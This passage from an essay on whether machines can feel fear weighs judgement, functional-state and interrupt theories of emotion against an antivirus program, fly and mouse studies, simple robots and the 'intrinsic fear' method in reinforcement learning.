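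The program's threshold depends on the cost of a miss only relative to the cost of a false alarm. Under the rule given earlier, costs of 10 for a false alarm and 1,000 for a miss give the same threshold as costs of 1 and 100. A program that stores only the threshold therefore has no record of whether a miss would shut down a hospital or spoil a holiday photograph. It doesn't judge how harmful a miss would be, although whoever chose the threshold may have done so.

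Signature matching also has the weakness that it cannot recognise new malware. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, nicknamed Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. Vaidya discusses Anandi Hattiangadi's argument that Blockhead does not understand English, partly because it cannot produce or interpret a new sentence, but allows that it may have a limited kind of understanding. A signature database is a similar lookup table, so the same objection applies to it. Heuristics escape the objection because they can deal with new files, though they still need no concept of harm.

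A rabbit probably has no general concept of harm or of its own values. If fear requires those concepts, the rabbit is not afraid of the hawk, which few people would accept. If fear does not require them, the judgement theory needs another reason to deny that the program is afraid. One possible reply is to treat judgement as a matter of degree.

### Beliefs for thermostats

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argues that a machine as simple as a thermostat can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. Its goal is for the room to be OK. McCarthy considers such a description legitimate if it gives the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us predict or repair the machine. For example, if a shared computer will not run someone's program, an engineer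 might ask whether the computer believes the user has used up their quota. Similarly, "it believes this installer is a virus" is a good explanation of a false alarm.

McCarthy does not think the thermostat understands what "too cold" means. He says the internal structure of that sentence is "a part of our language, not its". He also prefers to ascribe only as many beliefs as are needed to account for what a machine does, so he ascribes none to stones. By this rule, we should ascribe to the antivirus program the belief that a file is malicious, which accounts for the quarantine, but not the belief "I am in danger", which would account for nothing more.

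The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this kind of ascription into a theory of belief. When we take what he calls the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) includes fears among the states we can ascribe in this way. In *True Believers* (1981), he claims that a system has beliefs if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. He applies the stance even to a clam, which keeps its shell shut for as long as it "believes there is danger about". He rules out a lectern, because saying that it wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know.

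Dennett grants the thermostat a few beliefs, half as a joke, but argues that they have little content. The thermostat has no concept of heat, and its control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank if someone connected it to different parts, so its state means little more than "the A is too F". He then imagines giving the device a way to see people shivering, a way to hear complaints about the cold, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, and makes it clearer what its internal states are about.

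This lets the judgement theory include the rabbit without including every detector. A rabbit's response to a hawk depends on sight, hearing and memory, and it affects where the rabbit runs and when it feeds again. The rabbit's brain could not be reused for an unrelated task such as sorting post, but a signature matcher could search essays for copied passages if it were given a different database. The program's behaviour monitoring is more closely tied to computers and would be harder to reuse, so the program as a whole is somewhat richer than the thermostat.

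*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* examines when attributing beliefs and desires really explains behaviour. An animal seeks food in many ways in response to many different stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers all of those cases and only those. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. The antivirus program's behaviour has a little of this unity. A known signature, a high heuristic weight and an attempt to format the disk can all lead to quarantine by different routes, and "it takes the file to be malicious" covers all three. Saying that the program is afraid would not extend this explanation to any further behaviour.

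### Fear in name only

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use the judgement theory to argue that language models could have emotions. As Vaidya reports their argument, emotions are clusters of beliefs, and nothing prevents ChatGPT from having beliefs of the right kind. They start by asking when we would be willing to ascribe an emotion, rather than what an emotion consists of, and they favour tests similar to Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. Vaidya objects that a machine could pass any number of such tests without meeting the conditions for having an emotion.

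Language models are better candidates for making judgements of danger than antivirus software is, because they can produce inferences that the label "malicious" alone does not support. A model asked about a suspicious parcel can explain what a bomb would do and who should leave the building. But even if we accept that the model believes this, the belief is about danger to the people in the building. To be afraid, the model would also have to value those people or judge that it was in danger itself.

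Programmers can easily make a machine look more emotional than it is by choosing suggestive names. The AI researcher Drew McDermott ridiculed such names as "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* gives the examples UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW. Renaming the heuristic weight FEAR would likewise leave the program working exactly as before. Saying that it quarantined a file "because its fear was high" would mean only that the weight exceeded the threshold.

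McCarthy's thermostat example withstands this criticism because he attributes beliefs to the thermostat based on what it does and how well those beliefs explain its behaviour. The thermostat would have the same three beliefs even if its manufacturer had never named any of its parts.

### The antivirus program

On the judgement theory, the antivirus program is not afraid, though it comes closer than on LeDoux's view that fear is a conscious feeling. We can reasonably say that it believes a file is malicious, in McCarthy's undemanding sense. It has at most a crude substitute for the belief that the harm would be serious, since its threshold reflects only how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. It tries to delete the file when disinfection fails, but it does not need to represent the possibility that both will fail. Above all, it does not judge that the file threatens the program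 itself or anything the program values.

Programmers could supply some of what is missing by giving the program a record of which documents a file would destroy, whether backups exist, and how long the damage would take to repair. The program could then draw conclusions about harm instead of just attaching a label, much as some computer models of emotion already assess events against goals. It is less clear what would make the documents valuable to the program, rather than only to their owner.

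## The view that emotions are internal states with measurable properties

A fly cannot report a feeling, and nobody knows what would count as a fly's judgement about the things it values. Biologists studying whether flies have emotions therefore look for an internal state that explains the fly's behaviour, then check whether that state has the measurable properties that fear and anger have in people. Engineers could apply the same procedure to a machine.

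David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, set out this approach in *A framework for studying emotions across species* (2014). According to Paul and Mendl, Anderson and Adolphs define an emotion as an internal state of the central nervous system that gives rise to physiological, behavioural and cognitive responses. They put subjective responses in brackets because they do not expect every animal to have them. In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018), Adolphs and Andler defend the approach on philosophical grounds. They set feeling aside for now, but do not deny that it exists or that science will eventually have to explain it.

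Adolphs and Andler have two reasons for not starting from feelings. Infants, animals and people who have lost the use of language cannot report what they feel, so a science based on reports would have to leave them out. Pain and hunger also feel bad and move us to act, so it is hard to say why the feeling of fear is an emotion and the feeling of hunger is not. Starting from the brain also has problems. A theory tied to particular brain circuits would not apply to octopuses or robots, and recording a circuit's activity does not by itself show what the circuit is for. Adolphs and Andler compare this to trying to work out that a microprocessor was designed for computer games by measuring its circuits.

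### The alien scientists

They ask us to imagine aliens who are skilled scientists but have no concept of conscious experience. The aliens come to Earth and try to explain how people and animals behave. Some movements are easy to explain as a link between a stimulus and a response, such as the kick of a leg when it is tapped below the knee. Other behaviour depends on something the aliens cannot see. A deer might ignore a rustle in the bushes in the morning but bolt from the same sound in the afternoon. If the aliens know that a wolf chased the deer at noon, they can suppose that the chase left the deer in some internal state that has not yet worn off.

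Such a state is a latent variable, meaning that scientists infer it from its causes and effects because they cannot observe it directly. Adolphs and Andler expect the aliens' science to include a class of latent variables that roughly matches what we call emotions, though the aliens might not divide it into fear, anger and sadness as we do. These states would control behaviour at a level between reflex and deliberation. A reflex has one kind of input, one kind of output and a fixed, very short duration. Deliberation can take anything into account, lead to any action and go on indefinitely. Fear, for example, makes an animal want to get away from a predator, but other processes determine whether it turns left or right.

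The thought experiment makes it plausible that a science of behaviour needs internal states, but it is less convincing about which states the aliens would group together. Hunger comes in degrees, lasts for hours and changes much of what an animal does, yet Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, does not count it as an emotion because it is not about anything in the animal's surroundings. He excludes thirst and pain for the same reason, and moods because they do not come and go quickly enough. Aliens unfamiliar with the word "emotion" might see no reason to exclude these states.

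### The properties on the list

Anderson and Adolphs began with four properties, the most basic of which is valence. Its simplest sign in animals is approach or withdrawal. A foal approaches its mother for milk and backs away from a loud noise, and even a roundworm moves towards some smells and away from others.

A state has scalability if it varies in intensity and its effects change with that intensity. As the state intensifies, an animal may do more of the same thing, as when a hen runs faster towards better food, or it may switch to a different behaviour. For example, an octopus may camouflage itself when a threat is mild, then squirt ink and jet away when the threat becomes severe.

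Persistence means that the state outlasts the event that triggered it. In many mammals, heart rate and stress hormones stay high for minutes or hours after a threat. Paul and Mendl suggest that this is useful where dangers come in clusters, since an animal that has met one predator may be in a place with several. Persistence is different from strength, since, as *Examining affective structure in chickens* points out, one unpleasant event might have a mild but long-lasting effect and another a powerful but brief one.

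Generalisation means that many kinds of trigger can cause the state, and that the state affects responses to unrelated things. A tiger, a bear or a person with a gun can all cause fear. *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons* reports that a startling sound strengthens a fish's startle response to a looming shape. Researchers test for subtler effects by teaching an animal that one signal predicts a reward and another a punishment, then presenting a signal in between. The animal's response to this ambiguous signal changes with its recent experience of other rewards and punishments. Paul and Mendl cite such results in mammals, birds and insects.

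Adolphs calls the arrangement behind generalisation "fan-in, fan-out". Many different inputs converge on one internal state, which produces many different outputs. This might be useful because it requires fewer links. An animal that faces 20 kinds of danger and has 10 possible responses would need up to 200 links to connect each danger directly to each response, but only 30 if they all connect through one central state. Adolphs and Andler think behaviourists failed to explain complex behaviour because they tried to do without such states.

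Later versions of the list include coordination across the whole organism. When a mouse flees, its breathing, blood pressure, heart rate and muscles change together. Adolphs traces much of this coordination to the periaqueductal grey, a structure deep in the brain that receives information about threats from several regions and sets off the combined response. Emotions also take priority over whatever the animal was doing, involve some appraisal of the situation, and often produce expressions that other animals can read.

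Adolphs argues that reflexes also have priority and valence, so neither property can distinguish an emotion from a reflex. Generalisation and scalability begin to do so. In crayfish and squid, for example, a few neurons, or even one, can trigger an escape. Adolphs does not count this response as an emotion because it is brief, all-or-none and closely tied to its trigger. A zebrafish larva's hunting is closer to an emotion because it is coordinated and persistent, but the circuit responds only to specific movements of the prey and produces a narrow set of actions. The courtship displays of birds are also persistent, but they tend to be all-or-none and few stimuli trigger them. Adolphs concludes that where we draw the line between these cases and true emotions may be "more a matter of convention than scientific discovery".

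### Most of the properties, and a history

Adolphs and Andler say an emotion should have most of the properties on the list, but it does not need all of them. They treat emotions as functional states that do not require a brain, so they believe robots could in principle have emotions.

They add that identifying a functional state requires knowing what the state is for, which depends on its history rather than its present causes and effects. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a chemical burn that a dermatologist cannot tell from sunburn is still not sunburn, because the sun did not cause it. Similarly, they claim that if a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person suddenly came into existence, it would have no emotions at first, even though it behaved exactly like the original, because none of its states would yet be for anything. The relevant history is mostly evolution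 and learning for animals, and would be engineering for a robot.

In a comment published with Adolphs and Andler's paper, Scarantino objects that their view faces a dilemma. The aliens identify emotions by watching what creatures do now. If that is enough, the copy has emotions, since it does everything the original does. If not, the aliens cannot tell from their observations which states are emotions. Adolphs and Andler reply that we need history to distinguish a properly working state from a malfunctioning one. A laboratory rat's fear of a tone does not help it survive in the experiment, but we can still say what the fear is for, because the same state protected rats in the wild.

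This reply explains why biologists should care about history, but it doesn't show that the copy has no emotions. We might have good reason to think the copy was afraid even if we don't know whether its racing heart was a malfunction. The requirement also makes little difference to an antivirus program, because its makers gave it a purpose, which is why we can call a false alarm an error.

### Flies under stress

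When a shadow passes over a fly, the fly may run or freeze. Paul and Mendl note that this could be a reflex, or it could express an internal state that persists and affects what the fly does next. One way to find out is to watch what the fly does after the shadow has gone. In *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State of Defensive Arousal in Drosophila* (2015), William Gibson, Anderson and colleagues repeatedly passed a shadow over fruit flies in an enclosed arena. This made the flies move faster and hop more. Feeding flies scattered and did not return to the food at once when the shadows stopped. The more shadows there had been, the longer they stayed away.

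A simple reflex would not explain this delay, since the flies avoided the food while nothing was passing overhead. Similarly, repeated puffs of air make flies more active, and the activity lasts longer after more or stronger puffs.

*Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* (Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a rodent anxiety test for flies. An anxious mouse in an open arena tends to keep to the edges. The team put single flies into circular arenas one centimetre across, filmed them for ten minutes, and measured how close they kept to the wall and how far they walked. They treated wall-following as a sign of valence and walking as a sign of arousal.

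In one experiment, male flies spent a day alone, without food, on a shaking platform that kept them awake. Afterwards they walked more and kept closer to the wall. A day later, after food, rest and the company of other flies, including females, they were back to normal. Unstressed flies tested on three successive days showed no such change.

Milder treatments had similar effects. Sharply tapping the arena on a table five times made male flies keep closer to the wall, and a second round of tapping strengthened this effect. The effect wore off within half an hour. Ten electric shocks, a minute apart, increased both wall-following and walking. The flies had recovered by the next day, but a second set of shocks increased only wall-following. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which an animal becomes less active after receiving shocks it cannot control.

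They argue that the results fit all four of Anderson and Adolphs's original properties. Bad treatment generally increased wall-following and good treatment generally reduced it, which suggests valence. Longer isolation had a larger effect, which suggests scalability. Most of the treatments ended before the test began, so their effects must have persisted at least briefly. Different kinds of stress also produced similar behaviour, which is some evidence of generalisation.

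The case for generalisation is the weakest, as the team partly concedes. A fly in a small bare arena can do little except walk or stand still, near the wall or away from it, so different treatments are likely to produce similar results. The experiments also test only whether many causes can lead to one kind of behaviour, not whether one cause can change other behaviours, such as making a shaken fly slower to approach food. The starved flies are another problem, because hunger makes flies more active and Adolphs does not count hunger as an emotion.

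The drug and genetic results are hard to interpret. According to the text, the anti-anxiety drug diazepam reduced wall-following, but according to the graph's caption, it increased it. The results section and the discussion also contradict each other on whether altering the flies' serotonin system reduced or increased wall-following. The behavioural experiments do not depend on these results, and they give reasonable evidence that a stressed fly is in a state that lasts and varies in intensity. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues state that they did not test whether flies have conscious feelings.

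### How a state can persist in a mouse's brain

When a male mouse meets an intruder in its cage, neurons in part of its hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, become more active. According to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, they can stay active for minutes after an experimenter removes the intruder. If a second intruder arrives soon afterwards, the mouse is more likely to attack and attacks sooner, so something in the mouse seems to have kept it ready to fight.

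In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) proposed a mechanism for aggression in mice. A line attractor works like a ball in a long, level gutter. The ball rolls back down if pushed up the side, but stays where it is left if pushed along the gutter. The ball's position stands for the combined activity of many neurons. Its distance along the gutter represents how aggressive the mouse is, and its tendency to stay put explains why the aggression lasts. The same mechanism would therefore account for both scalability and persistence.

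Recordings alone do not show that these neurons maintain the state themselves, since they might reflect activity from elsewhere in the brain. To test this, researchers had to change the activity directly, using equipment that holds the mouse's head still and so prevents it from fighting. Many of the same neurons also respond when a mouse watches other mice fight, so Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, let their mice watch a fight and identified the neurons that contributed most to the line attractor.

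They then removed the fighting mice and used light to activate five of these neurons for two seconds at a time, with 20 seconds between pulses. In the eight mice they tested, activity rose with successive pulses and did not fall back to its starting level in between. It stopped rising after about three pulses. When the team activated five neurons of a different kind in seven mice, activity jumped briefly and then returned to where it had been. If they had first moved the activity along the line, it returned to its new position rather than its original one.

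These results are strong evidence that the network helps to sustain its own activity. Neurons that the team had not activated directly also kept building up activity, and the team's computer models matched the results best when the neurons had dense connections and communicated slowly. But activating the neurons caused no obvious change in the mouse's behaviour, so the experiment does not show that the artificial activity made the mouse aggressive. The experiment concerns aggression, and *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes a similar mechanism in female mice during mating, which suggests that brains use it for more than one kind of state. Neither study shows whether fear works this way.

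### Whether the list is too easy to meet

The properties would be less impressive if very simple things had them. A hot stove stays hot after the gas goes off, and its heat comes in degrees. No one would call the stove afraid, of course, because it lacks most of the other properties. But a programmer could supply several more in an afternoon. Gibson and colleagues found that they could model their flies' behaviour with a leaky integrator, a quantity that rises with each stimulus and drains away between stimuli. In an antivirus program, this could be a single number, the alert level, which the program updates every minute:

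new level = 0.9 × old level + number of alarms in the last minute.

Three alarms in one minute would raise the level from 0 to 3, and ten minutes later it would still be about 1. If a higher level made the program treat every file more strictly and restrict network access, the level would have persistence, scalability and some generalisation. It seems absurd to say the program would then be afraid.

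One reply is to accept that the program would have something like an emotion, but only to a very small degree. This fits Adolphs's view that nature contains many intermediate cases between reflexes and emotions. He describes the properties as ones that an engineer would build into an artificial system to control behaviour at this level. The reply is consistent, but if a number that fades over time is enough for a little fear, we learn almost nothing from hearing that a machine has it.

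Defenders of this view could instead require an emotion to have more of the listed properties. The program's number isn't used to weigh up a situation, and it doesn't coordinate a whole organism. But a programmer could add simple versions of these properties one at a time. Requiring more of them would make the program more tedious to write without obviously making the result more like fear.

A better reply is that the properties must belong to a single state that links a wide range of causes and effects. The alert level is a single state, but its causes are all alarms about files, and its effects are changes to a few settings. A frightened rabbit's state draws on sight, sound, smell and memory, and it changes the rabbit's heartbeat, attention, movement and feeding. Adolphs suggests that emotions evolved when brains became able to recognize what related challenges have in common, such as what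 makes a hawk and a fox both dangerous. On this reply, a system that can do very little cannot have much of an emotion, however cleverly someone programs it.

These properties are also stronger evidence of a richer internal state when researchers find them in an animal than when a programmer builds them into a program. Flies did not evolve to pass Anderson and Adolphs's test, so a fly's passing it is some evidence that the fly has a richer internal state, of which the researchers have measured only part. But if a programmer adds a number that fades over time because persistence is on the list, we learn nothing about the rest of the program from its persistence. Adolphs and Andler can accept this point, since they regard the list as a provisional guide for research, not a definition of emotion.

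Scarantino has a different worry, that the list consists of commonplaces about emotion and may not describe any single kind of state. He prefers one theory for brief, intense emotions that many species share, and another for milder, longer-lasting ones that depend on language and occur only in humans. Adolphs and Andler answer that intensity and duration are matters of degree, so one theory can cover both. If Scarantino is right, though, a machine might have states of one kind but not the other, and asking whether it has "emotions" would be too vague.

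### Whether this is still a theory of emotion

Even a much better list of properties would leave out feeling, which LeDoux thinks is what the word "fear" refers to. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, call emotion "first and foremost, a category of human conscious experience", although they also defend using definitions that leave out experience in animal research. The worry is that a scientist who leaves it out is no longer studying emotion.

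Adolphs and Andler reply that scientists study vision and memory in the same way. Researchers have learned a great deal about how animals see without knowing what seeing is like for them. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* adds that we can detect colour blindness in other people by testing how they respond, without sharing their experience. But people who ask whether an animal is afraid often want to know whether it is suffering, while people who ask about vision often want to know what an animal can detect and do. Adolphs and Andler acknowledge that feeling seems more central to emotion than to vision, and that this may weaken the comparison.

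The approach also conflicts with ordinary usage in some human cases. Someone may feel awe at a piece of music, but that awe may lack many of the properties on the list and have no clear survival value. Adolphs and Andler are inclined to say that it may not be an emotion. Most people would find that odd, and they could reasonably conclude that the list describes one important group of emotions and misses others.

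In animal research, changing the subject from feelings to measurable states does little harm as long as everyone knows about the change. *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* observes that most researchers now accept that animals have emotions and disagree mainly about feelings. The two questions can also be separated for machines, because we could find every property on the list in a machine and still not know whether it felt anything.

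### The antivirus program

By these standards, the antivirus program has something close to a reflex. Its scan has priority, since the program keeps a file closed until the scan finishes. It also has a crude kind of valence, since it removes some files and lets others through, although it never seeks out the harmless ones. Reflexes have both properties too, so neither is much evidence of an emotion.

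Scalability is less straightforward. The heuristic weight varies by degree, but every file over the threshold goes through the same steps, no matter how far over it is. The response is therefore all-or-none, like a crayfish's escape, whereas an octopus changes its response when the threat is worse.

The program does not meet the criterion of persistence. It may log what it found and keep the infected file in quarantine for months, but neither changes how it treats the next file, even after a hundred infected attachments. The flies, by contrast, still behaved differently several minutes after someone shook them.

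The program only partly shows generalisation. It has some fan-in, since several kinds of evidence can cause an alarm, but very little fan-out, because the alarm leads to the same few responses and does not affect how the program treats anything else.

An antivirus alarm also doesn't coordinate the whole system the way fear does in an animal, as when a rabbit that has seen a hawk stops eating. The word processor, web browser and backup software keep running as before, unless the infected file belongs to one of them.

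## The view that emotions depend on how a system is organised

An alarm can redirect a system only if the system is already doing something else. When a hawk appears, a rabbit may be grazing, grooming or looking for a mate, and fear makes it abandon that activity and run. Some theorists think this power to interrupt is what makes fear an emotion. In their view, fear depends on how the part that detects danger is connected to the rest of the system, so two systems could have identical detectors even if only one of them were capable of fear.

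### Emotion as an interrupt

The psychologist Ulric Neisser complained in 1963 that computer programs pursued a single goal, while human thinking serves many motives at once and is never entirely separate from feeling. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, responded in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), where he tried to show how a program could have many motives and something like emotion.

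He assumed that the brain can attend to only a few things at a time and that a hierarchy of goals controls what it does, with every action serving the goal at the top. To walk to the 1400 block of a street, for example, a person repeats two smaller programs, one for walking a block and one for crossing an intersection, until she arrives. The program for walking a block in turn consists of steps with the left foot and the right.

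A system like this can serve several goals by queuing them, so that a new goal waits until the program for the current one has finished. This works for hunger if hunger sets in long enough before the body runs out of food. It does not work if a woman walking to the 1400 block is crossing a street when a truck comes round the corner, because the goal of avoiding the truck would wait until she reached the block, when it would be too late to jump.

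Simon therefore added an interrupt system, which he identifies with emotion. A process must keep watching for urgent conditions while the system does other things, and it must be able to replace the current program with another. The system may later return to the old program or abandon it. Three kinds of need can trigger an interruption: sudden events such as a loud noise, urgent bodily needs, and associations in memory that arouse anxiety.

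A sudden noise also speeds up the heart and produces a feeling. Simon says little about either effect, though he assumes the feeling results from the body's arousal. If he is right, a machine with an interrupt system and no body to arouse would have the part of fear that controls behaviour but not the feeling.

The theory explains why people become less emotional with practice. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps stopping to attend to the road. With practice, balancing becomes part of the program she is already running, so the road interrupts her less and she shows less emotion. The calm bomb-disposal expert is a difficult case for the judgement theory but fits this pattern. She knows that the device could kill her, but her routine already accounts for the danger, so the danger does not interrupt it.

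Interruptions can also do harm. An intense stimulus that continues may keep interrupting the response it set off and so prevent the person from making an organised escape, which is a plausible description of panic.

### What an interrupt needs

Interruption alone is too common to count as emotion. Each time someone presses a key, a computer's processor suspends the program it is running, records the key and resumes. Simon himself mentions EPAM, an early program that modelled how people memorise syllables. EPAM could interrupt its learning to attend to a new syllable, but nobody would call that fear.

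EPAM had one task, and attending to the next syllable was part of it. Simon's theory is about an organism with many needs, in which an urgent need displaces a goal that serves another need. This kind of interrupt requires an ongoing activity, a rival need and some way to rank the two. A household smoke alarm monitors for smoke all day, as Simon requires, but it has no other activity for smoke to interrupt, no rival need and no way to rank them.

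Even this richer kind of interruption includes states that most people would not call emotions. Severe thirst can drive out every other goal, and Simon's theory treats it like fear. He also concedes that the theory probably does not cover the intense emotion people may feel while listening to music. A steady dread of old age is another hard case, since it can affect someone's life for years without ever interrupting what they are doing.

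A system needs some standard of importance to rank a threat against a meal. The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda called such standards concerns, meaning lasting goals or needs against which a system appraises events. Frijda and Swagerman (1987) applied the idea to a computer system with several concerns and limited resources. Only a system that meets both conditions needs to let one event take control away from another, because a system with one concern never has to choose between concerns, and a system with unlimited resources could deal with every event at once.

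In *Fear*, a paper about a simulated robot, Herrera and Moffat (2005) follow Frijda in treating concerns as the features that make an agent the kind of agent it is. On this account, a system can have a concern that its designer did not write into it. Their example, borrowed from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer network that works only with a limited number of users, which makes the number of users one of its concerns.

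That seems too generous, because a bridge that collapses under more than forty tonnes would then have a concern about weight. It would be more reasonable to say that a network had a concern if it measured its own load and dropped less important traffic as it approached the limit, because the concern would then affect what the network did.

### Alarms and layers

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, asks which kinds of interruption are possible in which designs. *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (Sloman, 2002) divides the processing in an animal or a machine into three layers. The reactive layer, the oldest in evolution, responds automatically when certain conditions occur. The deliberative layer works out the results of possible actions and makes plans. The newest layer, which Sloman calls meta-management, monitors and evaluates the other processes and can partly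 redirect them. Some animals may have only the reactive layer, and others only the first two.

Sloman adds an alarm mechanism, a fast process that detects urgent situations and redirects the rest of the system. It receives signals from all the main parts and can send signals to all of them. It must act too quickly for elaborate reasoning, so it relies on matching patterns. This makes it prone to mistakes, although training may improve it. Nesse's smoke detector principle explains false alarms by the fact that a needless response does little harm. Sloman's account adds a second reason, which is that even an alarm with a perfectly chosen threshold has to act before all the evidence is available.

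If every alarm interrupted the slower layers, the system could never finish a plan. Sloman therefore includes a filter with a variable threshold, which partly protects those layers. A surgeon in the middle of an operation may ignore a noise that would make her jump at home.

The layers allow different kinds of fear. A walker who hears a growl may freeze before she has identified the sound, which requires only the reactive layer. She may also become afraid when she works out that the path ahead passes a farm with a loose dog, which requires deliberation because nothing dangerous has appeared yet. Days later, she may sit down to work and find that her thoughts keep returning to the dog. Sloman calls this a tertiary emotion, in which the meta-management layer partly loses control of attention. A system without that layer cannot have such emotions, because it has no such control to lose.

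Sloman later developed this account with Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz. Ortony, Norman and Revelle (2005) also distinguish three levels and call what happens at the lowest one "proto-affect". The term suits a system that reacts to something as good or bad but cannot remember, expect or interpret it.

Sloman does not think it matters that a machine's emotions would exist only in software. A chess program has states such as "checkmate" that no physicist could define, yet these states affect what the computer does. He compares them to poverty, which is also not a physical state but can cause theft. An antivirus program could therefore have a real alarm mechanism if its parts were connected in the right way.

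He does not think there is one correct place to draw the line between emotions and other states. He calls "emotion" a cluster concept, meaning that it refers to an ill-defined group of abilities. He thinks we should ask which states a particular design makes possible, and he considers it pointless to ask which definition is right. He remarks that awareness in a flea is very different from awareness in a chimpanzee. This is good advice for an engineer, but it gives little help to someone who wants to know whether a machine is suffering.

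### A vehicle that avoids light

One of the simplest machines that look afraid is a small cart that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. It has a light sensor and a motor on each side. Each sensor drives the motor on its own side, and brighter light makes the motor turn faster. If a lamp is on the right, the right wheel turns faster than the left, so the cart turns left, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light fades. Someone watching might well think that it feared the lamp. If the builder crossed the wires, the cart would turn towards the lamp and speed up, as if to attack.

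By Simon's standard, neither vehicle has an emotion. The lamp changes each vehicle's course, but neither was pursuing a goal that the lamp could displace. In Sloman's terms, each has a very small reactive layer and no alarm.

### A robot that evolved to avoid a predator

Herrera and Moffat simulated a robot with more internal structure. This small wheeled robot, the prey, shared a walled square with a predator robot and a small cylinder that marked a safe area. The prey's eight infrared sensors gave much the same readings for a wall, the cylinder and the predator, so it could not tell them apart from a single set of readings.

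The prey's movements provided the missing information. In earlier simulations, prey backed away from a predator at a steady distance, so one or two sensors stayed active. Near a stationary object, they moved back and forth, so the readings rose and fell. Herrera and Moffat turned this difference into a number. For a single sensor, the rule is

new level = 0.6 × (old level + (current reading × previous reading) / 2).

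If the sensor reads 0.8 on every cycle during a chase, the product is always 0.64, and the level rises from 0 to 0.19, then 0.31, and settles at 0.48. If the reading alternates between 0.8 and 0, as it might near the cylinder, the product is always 0 and the level never rises. When a chase ends, the level falls by 40% each cycle.

They fed this level into the neural network that controlled the prey robot and let the network's connections evolve. Selection favoured prey that avoided the predator and stayed near the cylinder, two goals that could conflict. In one run, the predator approached after the prey had found the cylinder. The level rose sharply, and the prey escaped and later returned to the cylinder. This is a small version of what Simon described, in which an urgent need interrupts a system's current goal and the system later resumes that goal.

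A second system labelled the robot's states, using thresholds that Herrera and Moffat set by hand after watching the robot. It labelled a high level with fast movement "fear", a high level with slow movement "joy", and a low level "desire". When only the predator was within 20 millimetres, the label was "fear" 73% of the time and "joy" 24%. When only the cylinder was that close, the label was "joy" 88% of the time.

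Herrera and Moffat compare the mixture of joy and fear near the predator to what an adventurer feels while overcoming danger. A simpler explanation is that the system was wrong about a quarter of the time. The names "joy" and "fear" are also wishful mnemonics in McDermott's sense, since they don't affect what the prey does.

The level is more interesting, because it affects the prey's behaviour and evolution determined how the network used it. But Herrera and Moffat chose the constant 0.6 by trial and error, changing it when the behaviour was uninteresting, and they give no survival figures comparing prey with and without the level. The experiment shows that a short-lived internal state can help a simple robot respond to danger, but it gives us little reason to call that state fear rather than a short memory of recent sensor readings.

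### Intrinsic fear

Other researchers have tried to make machines learn what to avoid. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In deep Q-learning, a common method, a neural network estimates the total reward the agent can expect after each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes a weakness in reinforcement learning agents that use neural networks. Once an agent has learned to avoid a disaster, examples of the disaster make up a shrinking share of its training data. Eventually the network forgets them, and the agent causes the disaster again. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that would have to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember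 that it should not. A larger penalty does not solve the problem, because the network forgets the penalty too.

The remedy is a second network, called the fear model. Whenever the agent meets a catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The number of states counted as dangerous is the fear radius. The fear model learns to tell the two groups apart, then scores any state from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to lead to a catastrophe within the fear radius. Because catastrophes are rare, the program has room to keep every dangerous example, so the fear model does not forget them.

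The program trains the fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples, though dangerous states are much rarer than safe ones in practice. Its scores will therefore tend to exaggerate the risk, broadly in line with Nesse's principle.

These scores change what the agent learns. Ordinarily, the main network adjusts its estimate for an action towards a target, which is the reward the agent has just received plus the best total it expects from the next state. Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty:

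target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action a′ available in s′. F(s′) is the fear model's score for s′, and the fear factor, λ, sets the size of the penalty. Standard Q-learning also multiplies the future estimate by a discount factor, usually just below 1, which Lipton and colleagues omit here.

They tested the method on a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher she stands, but she dies if she goes over the edge. Suppose she is near the top and earns 0.96 this turn. The network's best estimate is 50 for the state she reaches by moving up and 49 for the one she reaches by moving down. Without the penalty, the targets are 50.96 and 49.96, so the agent learns to move up.

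Lipton and colleagues set λ to 40 in this game. If the fear model outputs 0.3 for the higher state and 0.05 for the lower one, the penalties are 12 and 2. The targets become 38.96 and 47.96, so the agent learns to move down.

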